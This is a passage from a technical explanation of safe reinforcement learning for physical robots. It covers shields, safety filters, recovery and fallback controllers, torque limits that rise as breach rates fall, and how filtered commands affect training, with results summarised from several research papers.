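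The same check can enforce torque limits. Kiemel and Kröger lowered the limits of a simulated industrial arm by 40 percent. Without the check, the arm's policy exceeded them in 52.3 percent of episodes. The check prevented this and reduced the number of targets reached only from 8.90 to 8.20. The drop was larger for two arms in a shared workspace, from 8.43 to 6.18.

The method also ran on a real KUKA arm, which braked in time after the researchers turned a monitor into its path. However, the simulation has to include the shape and position of every obstacle, and the guarantee doesn't cover obstacles that move on their own. The method also needs a margin for error. The researchers set a safety distance of 1 centimetre, but a simulated four-armed robot came within 0.19 centimetres of a collision, partly because the program checked distances only 100 times a second and partly because the arms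 did not follow their planned paths exactly.

A legged robot can't simply brake in mid-stride, so the engineer has to know the states from which its fallback controller can bring it to a stable stance.

### Recovery with a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield requires a fallback controller and a region in which that controller keeps the robot safe, but not the robot's full equations of motion. Instead, the shield uses data to learn how the robot moves, with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Before each command, the shield predicts the robot's motion if it executed the command and the fallback controller then took over for a set number of steps. The shield permits the command if the robot would stay within its limits and end in the safe region, even allowing for the uncertainty. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over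 immediately.

If each check has a 0.0001 probability of being wrong, a run of 1,000 steps has at least a 90 percent chance of no breach.

The table compares the shielded learner with PPO-Lagrangian at the end of training. The results are averages over five training runs in simulation, and safety is the measured probability of staying within the limits.

| Task | Return, shield | Safety, shield | Return, Lagrangian | Safety, Lagrangian |
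|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200.0 | 1.000 | 188.0 | 0.910 |
| Balance the pole at a target cart speed | 30.7 | 1.000 | 171.0 | 0.811 |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 | 1.000 | 73.2 | 0.884 |
| Reach a target behind an obstacle | 22.9 | 1.000 | 34.2 | 0.000 |
| Hop forward on one leg | 1,000 | 1.000 | 624 | 0.000 |

In the task with a target cart speed, the shielded learner's return was 82 percent lower than the Lagrangian learner's. That loss may be acceptable if a fall would destroy the machine, since the Lagrangian policy breached its limit about one time in five. If falls do little harm, CPO offers a better compromise, with a return of 152.0 at a safety probability of 0.980. In the obstacle task, the Lagrangian learner's higher return would be of no use for a robot that breaks on contact, because the learner's policy never stayed within the limits. The shield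 did not always reduce the return, and in two of the five tasks it may even have helped the robot learn. However, the shielded learner also started with a working fallback controller, which the Lagrangian learner lacked.

These safety figures describe the robot after it has learned a good model. Early in training, the model's uncertainty estimates were unreliable and the robot breached its limits. On a real machine, those early breaches could cause damage.

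The hopping result is also less impressive than it looks, because the shield replaced the policy with the fallback controller at every step. The robot earned the maximum reward available for staying upright but made no progress by hopping. Goodall and Belardinelli say that practical performance depends on the quality of the fallback controller and the size of its proven safe region, and that finding large enough regions for complex robots remains an open problem.

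### X-Safe on a real arm

A shield does not need to look far ahead if the arm moves slowly enough to stop after each small movement and nothing around it moves. Any collision-free position is then in the safe set. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this for arms that handle objects.

At each step, X-Safe picks 1,024 random sets of joint angles from a region around the current ones and uses a simulator to check each for collisions. It cuts away the parts of the region where it finds collisions, then samples again, up to 12 times. It stops when a statistical test indicates that no more than 2 percent of the remaining region is in collision. If the policy's movement would leave that region, X-Safe shortens the movement without changing its direction. If the test never passes, a fallback controller moves the arm towards the centre of the region, away from obstacles.

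Beaudin and colleagues tested X-Safe on a real xArm7 with a policy that had learned from 100 human demonstrations to put an object in a bin. They placed a cylinder where the arm usually passed. Without X-Safe, the arm hit the cylinder in all 25 runs and completed the task in 52 percent of them. With X-Safe, it hit nothing in 25 runs and completed the task in 44 percent, but successful runs took 97 seconds on average, up from 54. The failures happened because the policy kept pushing the arm towards the cylinder while the fallback controller kept moving it away.

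The difference in success is only two runs out of 25, which could easily be chance, but the slowdown is clear. X-Safe had no collisions in its 25 runs, which is strong evidence that it helps, although its true collision rate could still be as high as 11 percent. The researchers also did 20 runs in which a camera estimated the cylinder's position, and again saw no collisions.

The researchers compared X-Safe with RAIL, a filter based on reachability analysis, in a simulated task of picking a can out of a cluttered bin. The policy alone succeeded in 73.3 percent of episodes but was in collision for 31.3 percent of time steps. RAIL reduced collisions to 0.8 percent of steps, but success fell to 53.2 percent. With X-Safe, collisions fell to 0.04 percent of steps and the policy still succeeded in 66.4 percent of episodes. When the researchers replaced X-Safe's fallback controller with one that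 simply stopped the arm, success fell to 44 percent because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

X-Safe's guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. It limits the region in collision to a small part, but a policy could keep choosing movements into that part. Beaudin and colleagues assume that the policy's choices are spread evenly over the region, which no training method ensures. The guarantee also covers only collisions, so the arm could still overload a joint by lifting something too heavy.

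### When the model is wrong

Like a safety layer, a shield is only as reliable as its model. Suppose a joint in the model can brake at 5 radians per second squared, but with a heavy load the real joint can brake at only 4. At 2 radians per second, the real joint needs 0.5 radians to stop instead of 0.4. The shield will allow that speed when the joint is 0.45 radians from a table, and the arm will hit the table.

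In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the robot wins by default if the environment does something the model rules out, so the shield doesn't guarantee safety in that case. Similarly, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small model errors can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem that always has a solution because it treats the limits as soft. Its plans steer the robot back to states where the original filter works again. This helps a robot that has strayed slightly over a cautious limit, but it can't undo damage such as a stripped gear.

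An estimate of the model's uncertainty helps only if it is sound. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that Bayesian linear regression, a common way to learn a model with uncertainty estimates, is overconfident if the engineer has chosen the wrong type of equation for the model.

Robust shielding deals with uncertainty from limited data. For every state and command, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues calculate a range that contains the true probability of each outcome with high confidence. They build the shield for the worst case within those ranges.

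On the wet stairs, for example, one slip in 50 short steps gives an estimated slip rate of 2 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends to 10.6 percent. At a slip rate of 10.6 percent, the risk of a short step is about 0.07, so a shield with a threshold of 0.05 blocks it. Four slips in 200 steps give the same estimate, but the upper end of the interval falls to 5 percent. The worst-case risk is then 0.04, so the shield allows the step.

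Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on small simulated problems, including a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and command. When samples were scarce, shields based on the best single estimate often failed to meet the safety threshold. Robust shields met it, but the learner earned less reward until there was more data. With very few samples, the probability ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses probability ranges, but its shield doesn't track past risk, so it can't limit total risk in the same way.

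Rare damage is hard to capture with this method, because no number of samples can prove that an unobserved event is impossible. If a gear breaks once in a million landings, an engineer would need millions of landings to learn that rate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineer knows which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has a known minimum probability.

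Only a simulator is a practical source of that many landings, and the researchers also drew their samples from simulators. The ranges therefore account for chance variation within the simulator, but not for differences between the simulator and the robot. If the simulated stairs are less slippery than the real ones, more samples only narrow the range around a slip rate that is too low.

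## Learning on the physical robot

Training on the robot itself removes the gap between simulator and machine. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot built for such training. A range of simulator-trained policies all walked on the real robot, but the one that was fastest in simulation was only sixth fastest there. Some earlier policies had learned to slide the robot across the simulated floor by jittering its feet, which didn't work on a real floor. The robot also learned to walk from scratch, without the simulator, in about an hour.

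On a real robot, breaches early in training count as much as later ones. The methods for training under a CMDP in simulation only have to bring the final policy within budget. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the stricter requirement:

J_C(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n

where πₙ is the policy that the robot uses in episode n. They point out that nobody can guarantee this without prior knowledge, because the robot has to act before it has any data. Their own method assumes that at least one starting policy meets the limit under every plausible model of the robot. Small risks still add up: at a 1 percent chance per episode of a fall that breaks the robot, 500 episodes will break it five times on average.

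Failures also create work for people. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that tips over a carton of milk while learning to take it out of a fridge. Somebody has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime.

A robot changes as its parts wear. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025) trained a platform supported by six soft, 3D-printed actuators to balance a puck. An actuator with about 80 hours of use was 124 millimetres long, compared with 136 for a new one, and extended 12 percent further for the same turn of its motor. A safety filter that models a new actuator would therefore mispredict the movement of a worn one.

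### Before and during the first trials

An engineer would generally start with limits in the motor controller, because they apply no matter what the policy commands. The Open Ant's motors shut down at 72 or 80 °C, depending on the type. For one of their two learning algorithms, Lupu and colleagues also narrowed each knee's range of motion to 20 degrees and each hip's to 45.

Many learning algorithms begin with purely random commands to gather varied data. Lupu and colleagues shortened this phase from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or from ten minutes to four, partly because random commands could damage the robot. The robot still learned about as well as before. A policy already trained in simulation or on human demonstrations can start with even less randomness.

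The engineer then adds a fallback controller that takes over when the policy's commands become dangerous, and a way to return the robot to a usable position after a failed attempt. Once the robot has run for a while with few breaches of its limits, the engineer can gradually loosen them.

### Tying torque to the breach rate

*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule for that gradual loosening. A policy transferred from a simulator to a real arm will make mistakes at first, and a mistake usually does less harm at low torque. The arm therefore starts with a low torque limit, which a program raises as breaches of the safety constraint become rarer.

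The rule starts from a bound on expected damage. Held and colleagues assume that the arm can do damage only while it is in breach of a safety limit, such as a maximum tilt for a cup it is carrying. If p is the share of time steps in breach and d_max is the most damage a breach can do, then

E[damage] ≤ p × d_max

They also assume that d_max is proportional to the torque limit, T_lim. With a suitable unit of damage, the arm meets the engineer's damage limit, D_safe, if

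p × T_lim ≤ D_safe

The program can set the torque limit, T_lim, to D_safe / p, where D_safe is the limit on expected damage and p is the breach rate. If D_safe is 2, a breach rate of 0.5 allows a torque of 4 newton-metres, and a rate of 0.2 allows 10. The rate is unknown before the first trial, so the arm starts with a torque limit below 2 newton-metres, which keeps expected damage under D_safe even if every step is a breach.

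The program has to predict the breach rate, because the torque limit and the policy are both about to change. It takes the rate measured in the latest batch of trials and adds two allowances, assuming for both that every changed action causes a breach. The first is the probability that the policy requests a torque at or above the present limit. The motor controller has been clipping those requests, so raising the limit would change what the arm does. The second allowance covers the next policy update. Held and colleagues keep each update within a trust region, and with the size they used for training on the robot, this allowance is about 0.13.

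Suppose the measured breach rate is 0.30 and the policy requests too much torque 7 percent of the time. The predicted rate is 0.30 + 0.07 + 0.13 = 0.50, which gives a torque limit of 4 newton-metres. If more training reduces the first two numbers to 0.04 and 0.03, the predicted rate falls to 0.20 and the rule gives a limit of 10. Held and colleagues let the limit rise by no more than 5 percent per update, so going from 4 to 10 takes at least 19 updates. Reductions aren't capped, so if the predicted rate jumped to 0.8, the limit would drop to 2.5 immediately.

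Held and colleagues tested the rule on a PR2, a research robot with two arms, which had to swirl a cup in a circle without tipping it. They first transferred the policy to a second simulated robot whose parts were 10 to 100 times lighter than those of the robot used in training. The torque limit started at 0.1 newton-metres and could rise to 3. In five runs, expected damage stayed below the chosen D_safe of 0.5, while a fixed torque limit of 3 led to much higher expected damage early on. When the researchers left out either allowance, expected damage exceeded D_safe. With the full method, it also exceeded D_safe in some trials with small batches, which give only a rough estimate of the breach rate, but not in trials with larger batches.

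The real PR2 had much more friction than the simulated one, so the researchers started the torque limit at 1.8 newton-metres, increased all the policy's torques by 30 percent, halved the variance of its random variation and set D_safe to 1.3. Expected damage stayed below D_safe in all three runs. However, because the starting torque limit was higher than D_safe, the first trials were no longer safe for every possible policy. They stayed below D_safe only because the arm was in breach less than 72 percent of the time.

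In a separate test, the PR2 swirled a full cup of almonds for 8.3 minutes. With a torque limit, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds over five repeats, compared with 18.2 without one, a statistically significant difference. Spilled almonds are the only damage the researchers measured directly. In their other results, they calculated damage as the breach rate multiplied by the torque limit, so those results depend on damage growing linearly with torque.

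Held and colleagues did not test the assumption that damage grows linearly with torque, and they note that the rule also works with other formulas. The choice of formula matters for damage to the robot. Under the linear formula, a breach rate of 0.5 at a limit of 4 newton-metres is as harmful as a rate of 0.2 at 10. But if damage grew with the square of torque, as motor heat does, the scores would be 0.5 × 16 = 8 and 0.2 × 100 = 20, making the higher limit 2.5 times as harmful. At a rate of 0.2, the limit would have to be about 6.3 to keep the score at 8. Neither formula fits a gear that is unharmed up to a certain torque and strips just above it.

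A low torque limit can also be dangerous in itself. The Open Ant needs about 0.66 newton-metres at each knee to stand on two legs, and it would collapse with less.

### Recovery policies and learned risk

A robot that needs its full strength can instead rely on a fallback controller. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' method, the fallback is a recovery policy, meaning that the robot learns it, and a neural network learns when to use it. The network estimates

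risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[risk(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 if the robot is already in breach and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If the discount factor γ_risk is 0.9, a certain collision three steps away has a risk of 0.73, and one 20 steps away has a risk of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over 11 steps before a certain collision.

This method needs no model of the robot, but it needs examples of breaches. Thananjeyan and colleagues collect these before training, for instance under human supervision, and keep updating both the risk estimate and the recovery policy as the robot learns. They scored each method by its ratio of completed tasks to breaches. Theirs scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation, and three times as high on a real surgical research robot that used camera images to avoid obstacles.

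In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that such a risk estimate can be wrong on a real robot because the estimate's early training data comes from a policy that seeks out breaches, so they use a simplified physical model instead. Their fallback controller takes over when a four-legged robot comes close to falling. It returns control only when the model predicts that the learner's commands would keep the robot out of danger for a set number of steps. Without that check, the two controllers could keep alternating at the edge of danger. The real robot practised difficult skills, such as walking with its feet close together and balancing on two legs, and fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes.

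Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, also look only a few steps ahead, but with a learned model. They trained a Franka arm on three tasks: pushing an object around a wall, pushing one past a moving flower, and kicking a ball without losing it. For each task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes demonstrating success, failure and recovery by remote control. The arm then practised each task for 50 episodes. Compared with the same learner without a recovery policy, it had 73.1 percent fewer failures that would require a person to step in. Its final task return was slightly lower in the wall task and higher in the other two.

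The short forecast seems to help. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a risk estimate like Thananjeyan's, failed episodes increased in four simulated tasks, including by 92 percent in a task with a rolling ball. The full method still had between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes in each simulated training run of a million steps. Most of the failures in the study would break or lose an object rather than harm the arm, so the 73.1 percent is not an estimate of how much robot damage the method prevents.

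### When the risk estimate is uncertain

A learned risk estimate is least reliable in situations missing from its training data, and an exploring robot will encounter many of them. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) therefore trained a network to estimate both an action's risk and the uncertainty of that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if either is too high.

The physical test used a Franka arm, which had to plug a USB connector into a motherboard slot without entering forbidden areas or pressing too hard. Each method had three separate three-hour training sessions. The table shows the average number of unsafe events per session and how often the final policy succeeded.

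| Method | Unsafe events | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, with no recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for breaches | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery policy with an SQRL-style risk estimate | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without uncertainty | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

SERL is a standard system for training on real robots, and SQRL is an earlier method that estimates risk but not uncertainty. SEVI had 57.1 percent fewer unsafe events than the SQRL baseline. Both used the same recovery policy, so the difference comes from when each method used it. The results also suggest that a recovery policy adds little safety without a good trigger, since the SQRL baseline was hardly safer than a simple penalty.

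Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. That count excludes the 50 failed runs Shithil and Liu used to set the thresholds before training. When they changed the cable layout or added distracting objects, the network flagged only 57 percent of the runs that became unsafe, down from 82 percent in familiar conditions. They say the method can't guarantee zero breaches.

### Falls while training the fallback

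If the fallback controller also has to learn, its own failures should be included in the total, as they are in *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026). The experiments were only in simulation, and the fallback controller was trained in advance to stand and stabilise the robot. During the main training, the policy controls the robot within a safe region around its upright pose, and the fallback takes over outside it. The region starts small and grows steadily, which gives the policy more freedom as it improves.

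The table compares falls with those of PPO without a fallback. HalfCheetah and Ant are standard simulated test robots, and Go1 is a model of the real quadruped.

| Robot | Falls, PPO | Falls, SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction, counting the fallback's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

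The last column applies if an engineer has to train a fallback on the same hardware for a single task. Reusing the fallback spreads the falls from its training over more tasks. Training it in simulation avoids those falls but brings back the simulator's errors. A real Go1 probably wouldn't survive even 830 falls. The training runs also took 8 to 16 million steps, while an 80-minute session on the real Open Ant contains about 40,000 steps.

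A poor fallback can be worse than none. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, inadequate fallback controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a fallback catches the robot before training anything else with it. That measurement should include combined faults, because a fallback that can handle each fault separately may fail when they occur together. According to *SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoids to protect themselves in unavoidable falls, real falls usually have several simultaneous causes, such as a drifting sensor and a push.

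### Resets

The easiest way to handle resets is to choose a task that rarely needs them. The Open Ant was rewarded for moving in one direction until it left a circle 30 centimetres in radius. The rewarded direction then changed to point back towards the centre, so nobody had to carry the robot back. A person still had to step in whenever the robot got tangled in its cables.

Joint limits can make resets harder. The Open Ant can keep walking after it rolls onto its back if its knees have their full range of motion. Limiting that range protects the robot from extreme poses but may leave it stuck upside down.

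Some robots can learn to get up after a fall. In *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators*, Ma, Farshidian and Hutter (2023) trained a legged robot to use its arm to soften a fall and to stand up afterwards. In simulation, it recovered from 98.9 percent of starting positions, and the peak forces inside its joints during falls were lower than with the methods they compared it with. They also tested the policy on the real robot, ALMA. But if 1.1 percent of falls leave a robot stuck, one that falls a hundred times during training will still need help about once.

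*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, a system for robot arms that automates much of what a human supervisor does. AutoSERL records one demonstration and marks two points on it, a safe place to retreat to and the place where the arm makes stable contact with the object. If the arm makes almost no progress between these points for 20 steps, AutoSERL moves it back to the safe point and replays that part of the demonstration. It also guides the arm back if it strays too far from the recorded path.

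With AutoSERL, a real arm learned to insert a USB plug in 8 minutes and then succeeded in all 50 test attempts. SERL, which started with 20 demonstrations, succeeded in 20 of 50 after the same training time. AutoSERL saves human interventions, but a person still had to label each attempt as a success or failure. It also switches off all its automatic interventions after one successful episode that needed fewer than ten. This lets the policy improve on the demonstration, but one success is weak evidence that the arm no longer needs protection, so limits on force and torque should stay in the motor controller.

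### Harm that joint limits miss

The Open Ant wore holes in its feet while learning to walk. The damage came from thousands of ordinary contacts with the floor, so it could occur even if every step stayed within the limits on joint angle, speed and torque. Lupu and colleagues covered the feet with 3D-printed rubbery socks. Walking also ground fine dust off the wooden floor, so the friction under the feet soon differed from that of the clean floor on which the policy was trained.

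A hip cover also broke under the stress of walking, leg housings cracked, and vibration loosened a power connector, which briefly cut communication with the motors. One leg broke during a training trial. The researchers repaired it in ten minutes and continued.

An engineer could add a cost term for some of this harm, for example by estimating foot wear from contact force and sliding distance, but only after noticing that feet wear out. Training on a real robot therefore includes regular inspection, which can reveal missing cost terms.

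### Stronger hardware or less exploration

Lupu and colleagues mostly tried to build a robot that could survive its own mistakes. Its legs can't hit each other, so it needs no constraint against self-collision. Its knee motors need to deliver 0.66 newton-metres and can sustain 0.82. A cheaper version needs 0.54, but its motors are rated for only 0.28. When the researchers loaded it so heavily that its joints stalled, one knee motor overheated and shut down after about 30 minutes. The sturdier robot's parts cost about $2,200, compared with $500 for the cheaper one.

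Soft materials are another option. Avtges and colleagues ran their platform for more than 80 hours without breaking an actuator. They cut through half of the actuators with bolt cutters, and the robot still learned to balance a puck almost as well as the intact robot had. They made the task harder gradually, starting with target positions near the centre. This kept the puck from getting stuck in a corner, where the robot would learn almost nothing.

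Sturdy hardware protects against mistakes that nobody predicted, which no risk estimate can do. But it is much easier to build for small robots, such as the 1.2-kilogram Open Ant. A robot twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much, while its parts have only four times the cross-section to bear the load. Larger motors add weight, so the robot hits the ground harder when it falls. Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that more complex robots could require much more effort.

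Restricting exploration works on a robot that the engineer can't redesign, but it has its own drawbacks. Held and colleagues note that learning may slow because the policy has to adapt to each new torque limit. Recovery policies require demonstrations or a good controller, and neither kind of restriction prevents wear from normal use.

The two approaches work best together. Cheap, replaceable parts can absorb frequent small damage, while strict limits protect the parts that are expensive or slow to replace. On the Open Ant, that means letting the socks wear out but shutting down a motor before it burns out.

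## What a policy learns when its commands are overridden

When a policy trains behind a safety filter, some of its commands never reach the motors. The engineer has to decide whether the training data should store the command the policy proposed or the one the robot executed, and whether to reduce the reward for each override. These decisions affect what the policy proposes near a limit and how it behaves if someone later removes the filter.

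### Which command to store

After every step, the training program stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state, and the learner uses these records to improve the policy. Suppose a joint near the end of its range may move at no more than 1 radian per second. The policy proposes 1.6, the filter cuts this to 1.0, and the joint moves at 1.0. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list four ways to record this step:

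- store the proposed command, 1.6, with the reward the robot earned
- store the proposed command and deduct a penalty for the override
- store the executed command, 1.0
- store two records, one with the penalised proposal and one with the executed command

If the program stores the proposal, the learner treats the filter as part of the environment and learns that proposing a speed of 1.6 has the same result as proposing 1.0. If the program stores the executed command, the record correctly describes what a speed of 1.0 does, but it doesn't show whether the filter changed the proposal.

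The learning algorithm limits the choice of which command to store. PPO and other on-policy methods assume that the current policy chose the actions in the data, so they need the proposed command. Off-policy methods can learn from actions that another controller chose, so Krasowski and colleagues suggest that storing the executed command suits these methods better.

The filter changes what the robot does, whether the program stores the original command or the corrected one. A filter that makes the smallest possible correction moves every excessive command to the edge of the allowed range, so the robot spends a disproportionate share of its training there. This could add a lot of wear if the engineer has set the torque limit just below the level that starts to damage a gear.

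### Why unsafe proposals can persist

The filter reduces commands of 1.2, 1.6 and 5 radians per second to 1.0, so all three earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Many learners use a critic, a network that estimates the return that will follow each command. An accurate critic gives all three commands the same value, so its estimates don't favour lowering the command from 5 towards 1.

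With one joint, this does no harm while the filter is on, but with several motors it can reduce the reward. In a small demonstration, Markgraf and colleagues trained a critic for a single state of a simulated quadrotor, then adjusted the command 50 times to raise the critic's estimate. Without a filter, the command reached the best safe value. With a filter, it settled at an unsafe value, and the filter's correction did not bring it to the best safe one.

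Some engineers instead build the filter into the policy's network as its last layer, so the learner can calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed command. Beyond the limit, the command often doesn't change at all, since lowering a proposal from 1.6 to 1.5 still produces 1.0. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing does more harm in this arrangement, partly because with an external filter the critic's inevitable errors can leave a slight slope for the learner to follow. With suitable remedies, the built-in filter matched or outperformed the external one in a range of tasks.

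### Paying for corrections

The usual remedy is a correction penalty, which deducts points according to how much the filter changed the command:

penalty = w × (proposed command − executed command)²

In the joint example, a proposal of 1.6 receives a penalty of 0.36w, a proposal of 1.2 receives 0.04w, and a proposal of 1.0 receives none. Because the penalty shrinks as proposals approach the limit from outside, training now pushes them towards it. Krasowski and colleagues found that penalizing each override improved training on a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor.

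A correction penalty brings back something like the damage penalty that the constraint was supposed to replace. The engineer must again choose a fixed weight, w, that isn't on any data sheet, and the policy again weighs a safety term against task reward. But the penalty applies to the command the policy requests, not to the damage. As long as the filter works, it blocks a harmful command whatever the value of w, so the policy can't accept a broken gear in exchange for more task reward.

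In principle, the penalty need not reduce task reward, because a command of 1.0 moves the joint exactly as fast as a command of 1.6 and incurs no penalty. However, a policy in training adds random variation to its commands. If it aims for 1.0, about half its commands exceed the limit and are penalized, so it does better to aim lower. A large penalty weight w can therefore keep the robot well away from a limit that it could safely reach. If the filter is stricter than necessary, the penalty also discourages harmless commands.

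### Training a drone behind a filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured these effects on a Crazyflie drone. They made three changes to ordinary PPO training. A predictive filter checked every command, a penalty with weight α discouraged commands that the filter had to correct, and each episode started from a state for which the filter could find a safe plan. Because PPO is on-policy, the program stored the commands the policy proposed.

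The simulated drone had five seconds to fly a figure of eight and could earn at most 250 points. The ends of the path lay slightly outside the drone's position limits, so following it exactly would have breached them. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies without a filter, deducting β points for every step in breach. They then tested all the policies with and without the filter. The last column of the table shows how fast the commands changed in tests with the filter, and a high value indicates chattering.

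| Training | Training steps in breach | Return with filter | Return without filter | Command changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 74.5% | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
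| Filter, α = 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

The filter prevented nearly all breaches in training. A few remained because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a plan. In the final tests with the filter on, no policy breached a limit.

The gain in return was much smaller. The best filtered policies earned 214.1 points and the best unfiltered ones 210.3, a difference well within the standard deviation of about 14 between runs. Filtered training reduced chattering compared with PPO that had neither a filter nor a penalty, but so did a simple breach penalty. Policies trained with the filter and safe starting states also passed a return of 200 in about 40 percent of the steps that ordinary PPO needed, although each step took roughly five times as long to compute with all three changes.

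The researchers also trained policies for a real Crazyflie in simulation, then flew them with the filter on. The policy trained with the filter and α = 1 earned 316.1 out of a possible 375 points. PPO trained without the filter earned 263.5 with no breach penalty and 311.7 with one (β = 1), so the penalty was almost as good as filtered training in these flights. The penalised policy's commands also changed more slowly than the filtered policy's, but it had breached its limits in 14.3 percent of its training steps, compared with 6.3 percent for the filtered policy. No policy learned on the real drone, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would protect hardware during training.

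### When a filter costs no performance

Engineers often assume that a filter must reduce the return a policy can eventually reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an ideal filter does not. They call a filter perfect if it meets two conditions in every state of the safe set:

- it outputs only commands that keep the robot in the safe set
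- it leaves every such command unchanged

The policy trains behind this filter on task reward alone, with no cost, multiplier or correction penalty. The theorem's main result is that

V*_filtered(s) = V*_safe(s) for every state s in the safe set

The left side is the highest expected return any policy can earn behind the filter, and the right side is the highest any policy can earn without ever risking failure.

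The proof compares the choices available at each step. Suppose a robot can land gently for a total return of 2, firmly for 5, or hard for 9, but a hard landing strips a gear. A perfect filter allows the gentle and firm landings and replaces the hard one with one of them. Whatever the policy proposes, its return is either 2 or 5, so the best it can get is 5, the same as if it could choose only safe landings. The same argument applies at every later step, so the best return with the filter equals the best return using only safe actions. A trained policy whose filtered return is below the best filtered return is therefore below the best safe return by the same amount.

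The second condition preserves performance. If an overcautious filter also blocked the firm landing, the robot would still be safe but could earn a reward of only 2.

The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in the safe set and that rewards are bounded. The robot's dynamics, the reward and the filter must not change over time, and the same filter must stay on after training. Gear wear violates the assumption of unchanging dynamics, at least over long periods.

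Oh and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type will converge behind the filter if it still explores enough. This doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find the best policy. Aliasing can still stop a learner short of the optimum, because the theorem describes the best return available, not how easily a particular learner can reach it.

The researchers tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or crossing a wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle without crossing the surrounding walls. The car had more than 40 sensor readings, too many to calculate the safe set exactly, so the researchers trained a fallback controller and a network that estimates whether the car can still avoid a breach.

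The researchers built two filters from these parts. The rollout filter simulated each proposed command, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and allowed the command if the car slowed almost to a stop without a breach. The value filter used only the network's estimate. They compared both filters with CPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy learner. They ran SAC without a filter but ended each episode at the first breach.

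With the rollout filter, the car had no breaches in any of five training runs on either task. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than SAC or CPO. In the goal task, the filtered policies earned about as much as SAC. CPO earned much less within the 100,000-step training budget, though it caught up with longer training. In the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter gave the learner more useful data by preventing crashes that would have interrupted fast driving.

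These results fit the theorem, but neither filter was provably perfect, and matching other learners doesn't prove that a policy has reached the best safe return. The breach counts also cover only training on the task itself, not any breaches during the two million simulated steps used to train the fallback controller, which is 13 to 20 times the step budget for either task.

### When the filter is also learned

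For a humanoid, even the filter may have to be a neural network. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train one to minimise

(change to the command)² + λ × max(predicted harm + margin, 0)

A separate network predicts a command's harm, which is the worst constraint breach that would follow if the robot executed the command and then acted as safely as possible. The policy trains with this filter in place and on task reward alone, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem. But the theorem requires a perfect filter, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is an approximation, so the theorem does not guarantee that their robot is safe.

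With this method, an engineer no longer has to weigh harm against task reward, but still has to choose a large enough λ, the filter's weight on predicted harm relative to the size of the correction. In one simulation, an object had to stay within 1 unit of the centre of a line, although it earned more reward outside that range. With the researchers' chosen maximum for λ, all runs that could stay within the limit did so. With a quarter of that maximum, only 0.01 percent did. In a car task like Oh and colleagues' circle task, the same reduction lowered the share of safe runs from 100 to 95.3 percent.

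The car's policy did better when it could adapt to the filter during training. Without that adaptation, its return fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 98.4 percent.

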